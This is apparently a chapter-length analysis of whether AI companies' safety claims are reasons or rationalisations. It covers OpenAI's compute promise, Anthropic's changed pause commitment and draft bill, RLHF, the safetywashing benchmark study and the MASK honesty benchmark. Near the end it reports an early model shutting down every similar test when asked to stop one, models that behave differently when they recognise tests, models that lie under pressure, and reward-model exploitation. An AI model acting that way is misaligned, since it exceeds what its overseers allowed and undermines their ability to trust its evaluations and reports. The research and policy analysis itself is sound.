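Rationalisation by the safety researchers explains little of this episode. They could have rationalised the shortage by deciding that the work needed fewer chips or that OpenAI's other precautions were enough. Instead, the team kept asking for more, and its leader resigned and complained publicly. Some of those who stayed may have talked themselves into accepting the shortage, but nobody has published evidence of what they thought. Earlier, the promise may have persuaded worried researchers that OpenAI was careful, but a public commitment from their employer was a good reason to believe this rather than a rationalisation.

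The refused requests point more directly to a decision by managers. Those who controlled the budget repeatedly gave the chips to other work, and Leike, who knew the company well, blamed its preference for products. Commercial pressure is a plausible reason, but the published accounts don't show which projects received the chips or why each request was refused. Managers may have thought the proposals were weak, or been less willing to help Sutskever's team after he voted against Altman. OpenAI has also accepted a delay for safety at least once, when it paused some training in August 2026.

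The vagueness of the promise is the best documented of the three explanations, since anyone can read the announcement. It explains why OpenAI and its critics can still disagree about whether OpenAI broke its word. It does not explain the refusals, because a vague promise also left managers free to grant the team's requests. Most likely, managers preferred other uses for the chips, and the team had no firm claim to them because the promise had no schedule or named recipient.

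None of this shows what the managers believed about extinction. A manager might have refused the requests whether he or she thought the danger was remote or feared it and accepted the replaceability argument.

### How the promise fares on the four tests

The four tests concern a person's reasons, so here they apply only to the company's public claim that it is keeping its commitment. That claim is hard to disprove. The deadline is July 2027, and even then outsiders would need to know how much computing power OpenAI had in 2023, how much it later used for safety and what it counted as safety. Compliance with the 2025 clause is easier to check because OpenAI has to announce any adjustment, though OpenAI also decides whether a rival's safeguards are comparable.

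OpenAI's conduct counts against it. It already had the computing power when it made the promise, so it did not have to wait for any condition to be met. It could have satisfied almost any reading of the promise by guaranteeing the team a modest share from the start. Even so, OpenAI may have spent the full amount on alignment through other teams.

Few people who could say whether OpenAI kept its promise have no stake in the answer. Leike and the people who spoke to Kahn wanted chips for their own team, and OpenAI's executives had a reputation to protect. The senators had less at stake, but they received no figures to judge. The outside assessors could settle the matter if OpenAI let them examine its computing budgets. Their independence may depend partly on how freely employees can talk to them, one reason OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 drew attention. OpenAI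 cited a breach of trust, while one of the three said the company had objected to his contact with an outside assessor.

OpenAI also changed what it said the computing power was for, while maintaining that it was keeping the promise. In 2023 the purpose was aligning superintelligence, and by August 2024 it was safety across the company. Closing the team gave OpenAI a legitimate reason to name new recipients but did not require a new purpose. Altman presented the broader purpose as what OpenAI had said all along.

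## Anthropic's case for building frontier models, and its changed promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. The promise had a clearer trigger than the one OpenAI had made two months earlier, to provide computing power for alignment, which didn't specify when. Anthropic withdrew its promise in February 2026, before its models had, by its own account, reached the levels where keeping it would be hardest. The promise had been one of the main reasons for outsiders to believe that Anthropic would be more careful than its rivals, and the company's case for building AI depends on that belief.

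### The founding argument

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, left OpenAI because he feared it did not take the dangers of AI seriously enough, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. In a short explanation that Lawfare also quotes, Anthropic calls its decision to build a technology it considers potentially very dangerous "a calculated bet". It would rather have safety-focused companies among the makers of the most capable models than leave the frontier to others, which is a form of the replaceability argument. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives a longer version. The argument rests on three premises, each of which implies something that outsiders can look for.

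The claim that powerful AI is coming anyway relies partly on scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers give them more data and computing power. Several of Anthropic's founders made these laws precise in 2019, and the same team then led the training of OpenAI's GPT-3. But scaling laws don't show that anyone has to buy more computing power, and the people citing the trend had helped to create it. Anthropic acknowledged that its work on AI might have biased its view of how fast progress would be. If powerful AI is coming anyway, rivals should reach each new level of ability at about the same time whether or not Anthropic does.

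Anthropic also argues that safety research needs frontier models. Besides the familiar point that some faults appear only in very capable systems, it gave three reasons in 2023:

- Some safety methods work only on large models.
- Researchers need to see how a method's results change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence will probably have to come from experiments on large models.

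If this argument is right, Anthropic's researchers will discover important things that people with smaller or older models could not. The argument justifies training frontier models, but it doesn't justify selling them. Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and at first used it for safety research instead of releasing it.

The remaining premise is that a careful company at the frontier can influence its rivals and the law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this the "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits do so. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that Anthropic has also long argued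 that leading in AI gives it a place in policy discussions in Washington. If the premise is true, rivals should adopt burdensome precautions after Anthropic does, and Anthropic should support strict laws that would bind it too.

Even if all three premises are true, Anthropic could do more harm than good by speeding up the race. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In its 2023 essay, Anthropic wrote that it must make every effort to keep its safety research from hastening the release of dangerous technology. In *Anthropic*, a set of critical notes on that essay, Matuschak objected that the company had not discussed the strong incentives to accelerate that its founders, funders and employees would have, or explained why other companies would pay attention to its safety work.

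### What Anthropic said about speeding up AI

In the 2023 essay, Anthropic said it generally did not publish capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress", and that it would be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier abilities. It had begun releasing Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. These statements concern publication and timing, and did not commit Anthropic to never building the most capable model. Anthropic also warned in the essay that too much caution could leave careful researchers far behind the frontier.

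Some people outside the company recall a stronger assurance given in private, that Anthropic would not push the frontier forward. These memories are hard to check, and over several years a listener may come to remember "we don't want to" as "we won't". Anthropic's published position changed less than these accounts would imply. In 2023 it presented being near the frontier as a drawback that its research required. By November 2026 Amodei was arguing that Anthropic's influence is most effective when it leads.

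### The promise and its revisions

In March 2023, Anthropic said it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level only if it could meet safety standards. It made that commitment in September in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which used a series of AI Safety Levels. Each level was a set of safeguards that Anthropic would need once its models reached certain abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic described levels 2 and 3 in detail and left level 4 and above largely undefined.

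Anthropic said the first version of the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with its safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic revised the policy three times before removing this commitment.

Version 2.0, in October 2024, still barred Anthropic from training or releasing models without adequate safeguards, but gave it more discretion over how to judge the models. Anthropic would argue that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold instead of relying on tests specified beforehand, and would do full assessments every six months instead of every three. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below.

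In May 2025 Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards for the first time. That same month, version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy stopped requiring those safeguards to prevent sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees, from stealing a model. Anthropic explained that few employees could do this, and that the biological danger came mainly from many people gaining access to an unprotected model. The explanation is reasonable, but Anthropic narrowed the requirement just as it took effect.

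Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stricter measures are in the second group, and the policy says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments, and grades its own progress. It also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, which outside experts must review in some cases.

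Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises a delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has the risk under control, and Anthropic's own safeguards are not yet as good as theirs. Anthropic currently defines "highly capable" as able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

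Neither situation covers a close race against a careless rival, which is what the replaceability argument describes. The burden of proof has also moved, so that uncertainty about competitors now favours continuing. The old promise required a pause if safeguards were inadequate, even if Anthropic did not know how close its rivals were. Now Anthropic must delay only if it knows a good deal about its rivals, and it admits that it often won't have enough information.

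Some parts of version 3.0 are stricter. If Anthropic defends a decision to go ahead mainly by pointing to the risks other companies create anyway, it must publish a comparison with those companies and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. Publishing this makes the replaceability argument easier for outsiders to examine. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission, must both approve the decision. In its list of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) added in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, but this does not commit it to pausing.

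### Anthropic's reasons

In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said the policy had made its staff develop better safeguards, including software that blocks requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months, and California, New York and the European Union had begun to require them. But Anthropic gave three reasons why the old structure no longer worked.

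Anthropic's tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Claude passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.

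Governments had also been slow to act. Anthropic had hoped that evidence of dangerous abilities would persuade them, but politicians had turned their attention to growth and competitiveness, and safety had made little progress at the US federal level.

Finally, Anthropic thought that one company might be unable to provide the safeguards that the higher levels would require. It cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic said that it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

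In the policy itself, Anthropic adds that pausing is a collective action problem: if one company paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

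Some of these reasons support the change better than others. Unclear tests are a reason for caution, and Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards when it was unsure, but unclear tests are not a reason to remove the pause. The difficulty of later safeguards is a stronger reason, because a promise to meet an impossible standard could mean stopping for years. But the 2023 promise was meant for the case in which Anthropic could not meet the required safeguards in time, and the company says it knew then that one company probably could not achieve some of the later ones alone. The collective action problem was not new either, since Anthropic had warned of competitive races before it wrote the policy. The main new fact was that governments had not stepped in as Anthropic had hoped.

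### Did Anthropic change its mind or keep its conclusion?

On the charitable reading, Anthropic made a promise that depended on others following, and revised it when too few did. It published its reasons and admitted which hopes had failed. It also made the change early instead of waiting until it was about to break the promise.

On the other reading, Anthropic had settled on continuing to build and replaced whatever would have prevented it. In 2023 it hoped a conditional pause would encourage other companies and governments to act. In 2026 it argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe. Both positions allowed it to keep training. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it fears, in which a careful company pauses while careless ones press ahead, "has not yet arisen", so it changed its promise in anticipation.

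Both readings fit most of the public record. They make different predictions about things that outsiders mostly have not seen.

| Evidence | If Anthropic revised its view | If the conclusion was fixed |
|---|---|---|
| When executives first discussed removing the pause | After setbacks in law or in rivals' conduct | When a model approached a threshold |
| Alternatives they considered | Some that kept a narrower duty to pause | Only those that let training continue |
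| Response if rivals become careful or a strict law passes | Anthropic accepts a binding pause again | Anthropic finds a new reason for flexibility |

The timing gives some support to the less charitable reading. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence. Two weeks later it removed its promise to pause. But a sincere company nearing a threshold might also review a rule it doubts it can follow, so only internal records could show which reading is right. Anthropic could also have made a narrower promise, such as to pause unless a less careful rival overtook it.

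Anthropic's later conduct somewhat supports the charitable reading. In September 2026, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, and Anthropic later postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reported.

Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned in the month the company rewrote its policy and published a letter about how hard it is to let values govern actions. People at AI companies rarely describe this conflict themselves, and the letter suggests that at least one employee did not resolve it by deciding that the work was fine. But Sharma wrote about values and conduct in general, so his letter is poor evidence about why Anthropic changed its policy.

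### What the premises predicted

Anthropic's restraint in 2022 is some evidence that powerful AI was coming anyway. Anthropic did not release Claude that spring, but OpenAI still began the public race with ChatGPT in November. However, Anthropic was then young and little known, and a leading company that held back today might have more effect.

The evidence that safety research needs frontier models is mixed. Anthropic needed Claude Opus 4.6 itself to study how it behaves, and published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. Yet this research was necessary partly because Anthropic had built the model. Some of the company's other research did not need frontier models. By 2023 it had used small language models to make progress on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations take place inside a model. It also planned to study deception by training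 it into models too weak to be dangerous. The laboratory trial shows that rapid development can make safety research harder, because the findings come too late for the models they concern.

The best-supported part of Anthropic's case is its claim to have influenced others. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, agrees that policies like the RSP were a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic's peers had "come around to the same positions" it had argued for. The order of events fits his account, but other companies faced some of the same public pressure and might have written similar policies without Anthropic.

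Companies that copy one another's safeguards may also copy the exceptions to them. Ten months before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, OpenAI had given itself a way to relax its own requirements in response to rivals, so OpenAI may have influenced Anthropic in this case. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic says it cannot make.

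Nobody has measured how much Anthropic has sped up the field. That would require estimating when rivals would have built comparable models without competition from Anthropic. The companies hold most of the evidence, such as internal plans and release dates that managers moved up.

### The draft federal bill

If leading the field gives Anthropic influence over the law, its lobbying should show how it uses that influence. In May 2025 it lobbied Congress against a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI, accepting that this could harm its standing with the Trump administration. The lobbying angered administration officials, as Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill*, at a time when most technology executives were seeking the administration's favour.

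On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly offering members of Congress its own draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft would make developers test their most powerful models and have outsiders evaluate them. The government could block only models that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could ask for a model to be blocked, and a federal judge in Washington would decide.

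Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argued that this would make a dangerous project very hard to stop. The government would have to show that no milder measure would work, and each order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. He thought it was unclear whether even a credible 10% chance of human extinction in the following year would count as imminent.

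The draft would also stop states from requiring companies to publish safety plans, report incidents or undergo independent evaluation. Wiblin says this would cancel most of the main AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. In February Anthropic had cited the California and New York laws as signs that its own policy had worked.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, judged the draft more favourably. He called it "pretty reasonable" and said other leading companies had done less, but he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House of Representatives. In comments that thezvi quoted in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he said the draft gave the government less power to make rules and to shut down models in an emergency, but gave auditors better access to information. He added that someone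 who took safety seriously but did not trust the president to use those powers responsibly might still want to limit them.

Anthropic has reason to distrust the administration, which banned it from the Pentagon in February and made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Wiblin accepts this, but points out that the draft could have left the power to stop a model with the states, or let state attorneys general apply to the same court. Either change would have protected Anthropic from a hostile president without making it so hard to stop a model. Fear of the administration therefore explains the limits on federal power better than those on the states. Hashim concluded that business interests had taken priority over safety.

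Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied, and thezvi reproduced much of the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see Anthropic's published proposals written as a bill, and that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted. He said federal law should override state law only narrowly and in exchange for a stronger national standard. He argued that courts should act quickly in an emergency but guard against abuse of the power to halt a model. The damage thresholds came from existing California law, and the draft allowed a court to stop a company from using a dangerous model internally as well as from releasing it.

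Cimino promised to revise the section on state law and to reconsider the thresholds. Six weeks later Amodei proposed that federal law set a minimum and let states go further. He also proposed allowing training to be blocked when a model's abilities pass certain limits without matching progress in safeguards. These proposals are much closer to what Anthropic's founding argument would lead one to expect, but they came after the criticism, and the company had been willing to offer the terms of the earlier draft in private.

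### The four tests

Anthropic's 2023 promise was easier to test than most claims of its kind because the company had named a condition and said what it would do. If it had trained a model without the required safeguards, outsiders could have held it to that standard. The present policy has fewer such conditions, although Anthropic can still visibly miss the goals in its roadmap. The founding argument is harder to disprove. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he does not say what would convince him. Anthropic also warned in 2023 that the most dangerous possible future might look like a safe one until very powerful AI exists.

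Anthropic introduced the level 3 safeguards when its policy called for them, and in 2024 it disclosed small lapses, such as finishing one set of tests three days late. Nobody can say whether it would have kept its promise to pause. Thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Strictly speaking, it changed a policy it had always said it would revise, but a promise that a company can withdraw as the time to keep it approaches gives the public little protection.

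People outside Anthropic accept some of its reasons and reject others. GovAI credits such policies with shaping the law, and Bullock thinks the draft bill deserved some praise. Wiblin and Hashim doubt that Anthropic used its influence as its founding argument requires. Much of the case for continuing depends on internal evidence that none of them can see, about how close Anthropic's rivals are and how well its safeguards work.

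Anthropic's basic reasons for building have changed little since 2023. Amodei still justifies building by pointing to careful development and influence over others, and now adds that the industry must slow down. But the company has replaced the conditions under which it would have to stop. Governments' failure to act justified some revision, because Anthropic had counted on their help with the most demanding safeguards. That failure did not require a policy that frees Anthropic from its duty to delay if even one competitor is careless.

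## When safety research also makes models more capable

Anthropic argues that safety research needs frontier models. Some safety research also makes those models more useful and easier to sell. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed partly because they feared misaligned AI. OpenAI later used it to build ChatGPT. Such work is both safety research and capabilities research, which makes it unusually hard to tell a good reason for doing it from a rationalisation.

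### How people's comparisons train a model

A pretrained model continues the text it is given, so it may not answer a request. When OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3 in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, it produced a list of more story requests. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that people's comparisons of an AI system's behavior were enough to train it. People watched pairs of clips of simulated robots or Atari games, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. About an hour of this taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. The team included Jan Leike, who later led OpenAI's Superalignment team, and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. The researchers hoped to narrow the gap between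 what people want and what AI systems pursue, and also to make reinforcement learning useful for many more tasks.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3 in three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same request. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The team used these pairs to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a score.
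3. The language model answered new requests and the reward model scored the answers. An algorithm then adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept it close to the model from the first step, because it could otherwise learn to exploit mistakes in the reward model.

The reward model learns by predicting the contractors' choices. If it gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

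P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

With invented scores of 2 for A and 1 for B, the predicted probability that the contractor chose A is about 73%. Training minimises the average of −log P, where P is the predicted probability of the answer the contractor actually chose. That penalty is 0.31 if the contractor chose A and 1.31 if the contractor chose B, so a wrong prediction changes the scores more. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings similarly predicts who will win.

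### A safety method that sells

Contractors preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. When the two models were the same size, they preferred the one trained this way 85% of the time. On tasks that required using only the text supplied, the new model made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The final training stage used less than 2% of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-3.

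A model that invents fewer facts is both safer and more attractive to customers. Ouyang and colleagues trained models using requests that came mostly from OpenAI's customers. They concluded that, for those customers' tasks, improving the alignment of existing models was a better use of money than training larger ones.

They also gave a safety reason for wanting the method to be commercially attractive. If an alignment method makes a model worse at other tasks, a loss they call an "alignment tax", companies may decide not to use it. A method with a small tax is more likely to spread. The argument is sensible, but it lets researchers count commercial success as a success for safety, whatever else the product does.

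Doing what a user wants can also conflict with avoiding harm. The new models followed harmful instructions in most cases, and when told to be as biased as possible, they produced more toxic text than GPT-3. The contractors prioritized helpfulness when they supplied the training data, although the researchers asked them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness when they judged the finished models.

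### Did RLHF speed up AI?

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI until 2020 and defended that work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He thinks the simplest plausible ways to align AI all involve training a system on people's judgements of what it does. Before 2017, most researchers he spoke to thought this was impractical, so they took little interest in its deeper problems, such as actions whose consequences people cannot judge. A working version let researchers study real failures and supplied parts for more ambitious methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. He added that RLHF research is not automatically good for safety, and that each project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure.

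Christiano thought RLHF mattered little to companies' profits at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He was sure that someone would have developed RLHF eventually, and he argued that holding it back could make later progress more abrupt, since people would underestimate AI for longer. In a footnote added much later, he made what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models had accelerated AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

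ChatGPT had come out two months before the post. Critics replied that RLHF was almost the only important difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. One estimated that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities research as much as $10 billion of investment would have, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft, and attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF. Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because ordinary people could easily talk to it and had not noticed how good language models had become.

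Christiano and the critic disagreed less once they compared figures. The critic put that year's total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano was willing to accept. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, and the critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks. These guesses are for ChatGPT as a whole, while the "few days" in the footnote covers only Christiano's own earlier work, so the figures are compatible.

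Soon afterwards Microsoft released Sydney, a chatbot in its Bing search engine that became notorious for aggressive replies. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, the critic argued that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF and that the result was "economically unviable". The claim that Microsoft had not used RLHF was another writer's guess. Others thought Microsoft had trained Sydney badly, because older models without RLHF did not repeat themselves as Sydney did.

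Another participant suggested that RLHF improves a model's good answers only modestly and does more to prevent its bad ones. If so, the critics are probably right that RLHF was commercially important, because a company deciding whether to release a chatbot has to worry about its worst answers. Preventing those answers made the product safer and easier to sell. Nobody knows how much this sped up AI, since there was no otherwise identical product trained without RLHF to compare with ChatGPT.

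Some critics argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, safety researchers achieved nothing by doing it first, and if not, those researchers are to blame for the acceleration. Christiano replied that doing something earlier matters, and that any harm must be weighed against the benefit. He is right about both, but if companies would soon have built RLHF themselves, both the harm and the benefit are smaller, because safety research gained only a little time from having it early. Christiano estimated the harm in days but did not estimate how much time safety research gained. He conceded that most of the methods meant to build on RLHF had not worked well on GPT-3, so researchers could have waited. He had expected these methods to start working on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need.

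Christiano does fairly well on the four tests. His forecast about model size could be proved wrong, and he admitted that it was. His conduct matched his stated purpose, since his team went on to study how AI systems could help people with tasks too hard for people to do alone, and he left OpenAI in 2021 to work on theory. By his own account, his main reasons date from 2015. The third test counts against him somewhat, because people who knew the subject and shared his fear of AI were not persuaded. His financial stake was probably smaller once he left the company, though. His estimate of a few days is the weakest part of his case, because no event could refute it.

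A forum post by the critic Remmelt, *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, extends the objection to all technical safety research at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Remmelt argues that alignment methods help these companies sell products, and that looking serious about safety helps them recruit idealistic capabilities researchers and lobby politicians. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours disagreed and kept advertising jobs at the companies. But it had removed one advertisement that Remmelt complained about, because the job looked more like capabilities work than it had at first, so even specialists can find it hard to tell safety work from capabilities work.

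### A test for safety benchmarks

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring how much safety work overlaps with capability work, rather than arguing about what counts as safety. The title refers to presenting capability improvements as safety progress. Their test examines benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to score models.

They first built a single capability score from 12 benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. Let B be a table with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark, rescaled so that every column has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A technique called principal component analysis finds the set of weights, PC1, that spreads the models' weighted totals out most. The score of model i is its weighted total:

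capability score of model i = (B · PC1)ᵢ

Among 26 chat models, this one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in results. Ren and colleagues then calculated, for each safety benchmark,

capabilities correlation = correlation across models (capability score, safety score).

They used Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings. It is 100% if ranking the models by capability and by safety gives the same order, and −100% if one order is the reverse of the other. They adjusted every benchmark so that a higher score means a safer model.

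The following table gives invented scores for five models. The last column measures resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

| Model | Reading | Mathematics | Capability score | Truthfulness | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | −2 | 35 | 60 |
| B | 50 | 30 | −1 | 45 | 75 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 0 | 42 | 50 |
| D | 70 | 50 | 1 | 60 | 70 |
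| E | 80 | 60 | 2 | 70 | 55 |

Reading and mathematics scores rise together here, so each gets the same weight, 1/√2. Model E is 1.41 standard deviations above average in both, so its score is (1.41 + 1.41)/√2 = 2. With five models, Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6S/120, where S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. Only B and C swap places on truthfulness, so S is 2 and the correlation is 90%. For jailbreak resistance, S is 26 and the correlation is −30%. Anyone could raise the truthfulness score just by building a more capable model, but that would not reliably improve jailbreak resistance.

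The real results varied as widely:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Its answers suit human preferences | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats different groups alike | 33.2% |
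| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists attempts to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 40% as low and conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measure general capability.

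### What a high correlation leaves open

A correlation between scores is not evidence of anyone's motives. Ren and colleagues say that people can present capability gains as safety advances "intentionally or not". This can happen without a plan, they write, for example when other researchers treat a paper as safety work because a safety team wrote it. They also say that companies have a commercial incentive to look responsible, and that grant applicants have a financial incentive to appeal to funders who care about safety. They did not measure how often any of this happens.

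A benchmark that mostly tracks capability can still detect the effect of a safety method. Its correlation with capability is calculated across different models, whereas someone testing a safety method usually compares the same model with and without it. TruthfulQA has a correlation of 81.2%, yet Ouyang and colleagues found that their models gave truthful and informative answers to its questions about twice as often as GPT-3. They compared models of equal size, so size cannot explain the improvement. Their smallest model, however, did slightly worse than its GPT-3 counterpart.

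A high correlation between capability and safety scores may be good news, because it suggests that the problem will shrink as models improve and that safety researchers can work on something else. But capability may not be the only cause of the higher safety scores, since the developers who spend the most on computing power may also do the most safety training. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, because random scores would also produce one.

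Ren and colleagues go further than their results allow when they call alignment theory "counterproductive" as a guide to research. MT-Bench measures which answers people like, and a theorist who fears that a superintelligence will deceive its developers would not expect it to detect such deception. Some of the team had an interest in the outcome because they had helped to create several of the benchmarks, but the test did not simply favour their own work. Ren and colleagues judged WMDP not prone to safetywashing because more capable models score worse on it, but they found that ETHICS scores largely track capability.

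### Are more capable models better aligned?

Accuracy and honesty can change in opposite directions. Accuracy is whether a model's beliefs are true, while honesty is whether its statements match those beliefs. Ouyang and colleagues could not measure honesty because they had no way to tell what their model believed. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) addresses this by asking a model what it takes to be true, then checking whether it contradicts that answer under pressure. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy but −59.9% with honesty. No model in the main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. This contradicts the idea that honesty automatically improves with scale, although the models date from early 2025 or before and later ones may behave differently.

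Anthropic's reports from 2026 are more encouraging about how often models misbehave. In April, Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi read the evidence as showing that the model made the same kinds of mistakes as earlier models, but less often. Later that year, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 was better than Opus 4.7 on most measures of alignment, took fewer reckless actions and was more likely to report flawed code.

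Yet Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any model it had released, in a passage quoted in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*. Mythos Preview is more capable than earlier models and people let it work more independently, so a rare failure can do more damage. Its skill at programming and cybersecurity also helps it get around restrictions. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* includes a case in which a researcher asked an early version to stop a single test, and it shut down every similar test that anyone was running, despite specific warnings to be careful.

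Both of Anthropic's statements can be true, because total harm depends on how often a model fails, how much damage each failure does and how many tasks people give it. Suppose an old model fails once in 1,000 tasks and does 1 unit of damage each time, while a new model fails once in 5,000 tasks but does 20 units each time. The new model fails a fifth as often but does four times as much damage per task on average. If people also give it ten times as many tasks, total damage is 40 times as high.

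Anthropic ran these assessments itself, and it has a commercial interest in calling its models well aligned. It also reported concerning signs in Opus 4.8 related to evaluation awareness, in which a model may recognise a test and behave differently as a result. If models increasingly recognise tests, their results could improve partly because they behave better only when tested. Anthropic's statement about the greatest risk deserves somewhat more trust because a company gains less from admitting danger, although doing so also advertises the model's power.

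### When the claim is well supported

Researchers sometimes claim that work which advances capabilities or sales also serves safety. The claim is well supported when they name a particular failure, show that their method reduces it in an equally capable model, and consider whether the method also speeds up AI or leads people to trust models with more dangerous tasks. Research on RLHF meets the first two conditions for one failure, models inventing facts. The evidence that RLHF lowers the risk from superintelligence is much weaker, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their work did not directly address problems that arise only in superhuman systems. Anthropic's own tests give fairly good support to its claim that its newer models misbehave less often, but the company says this has not made them less dangerous overall.

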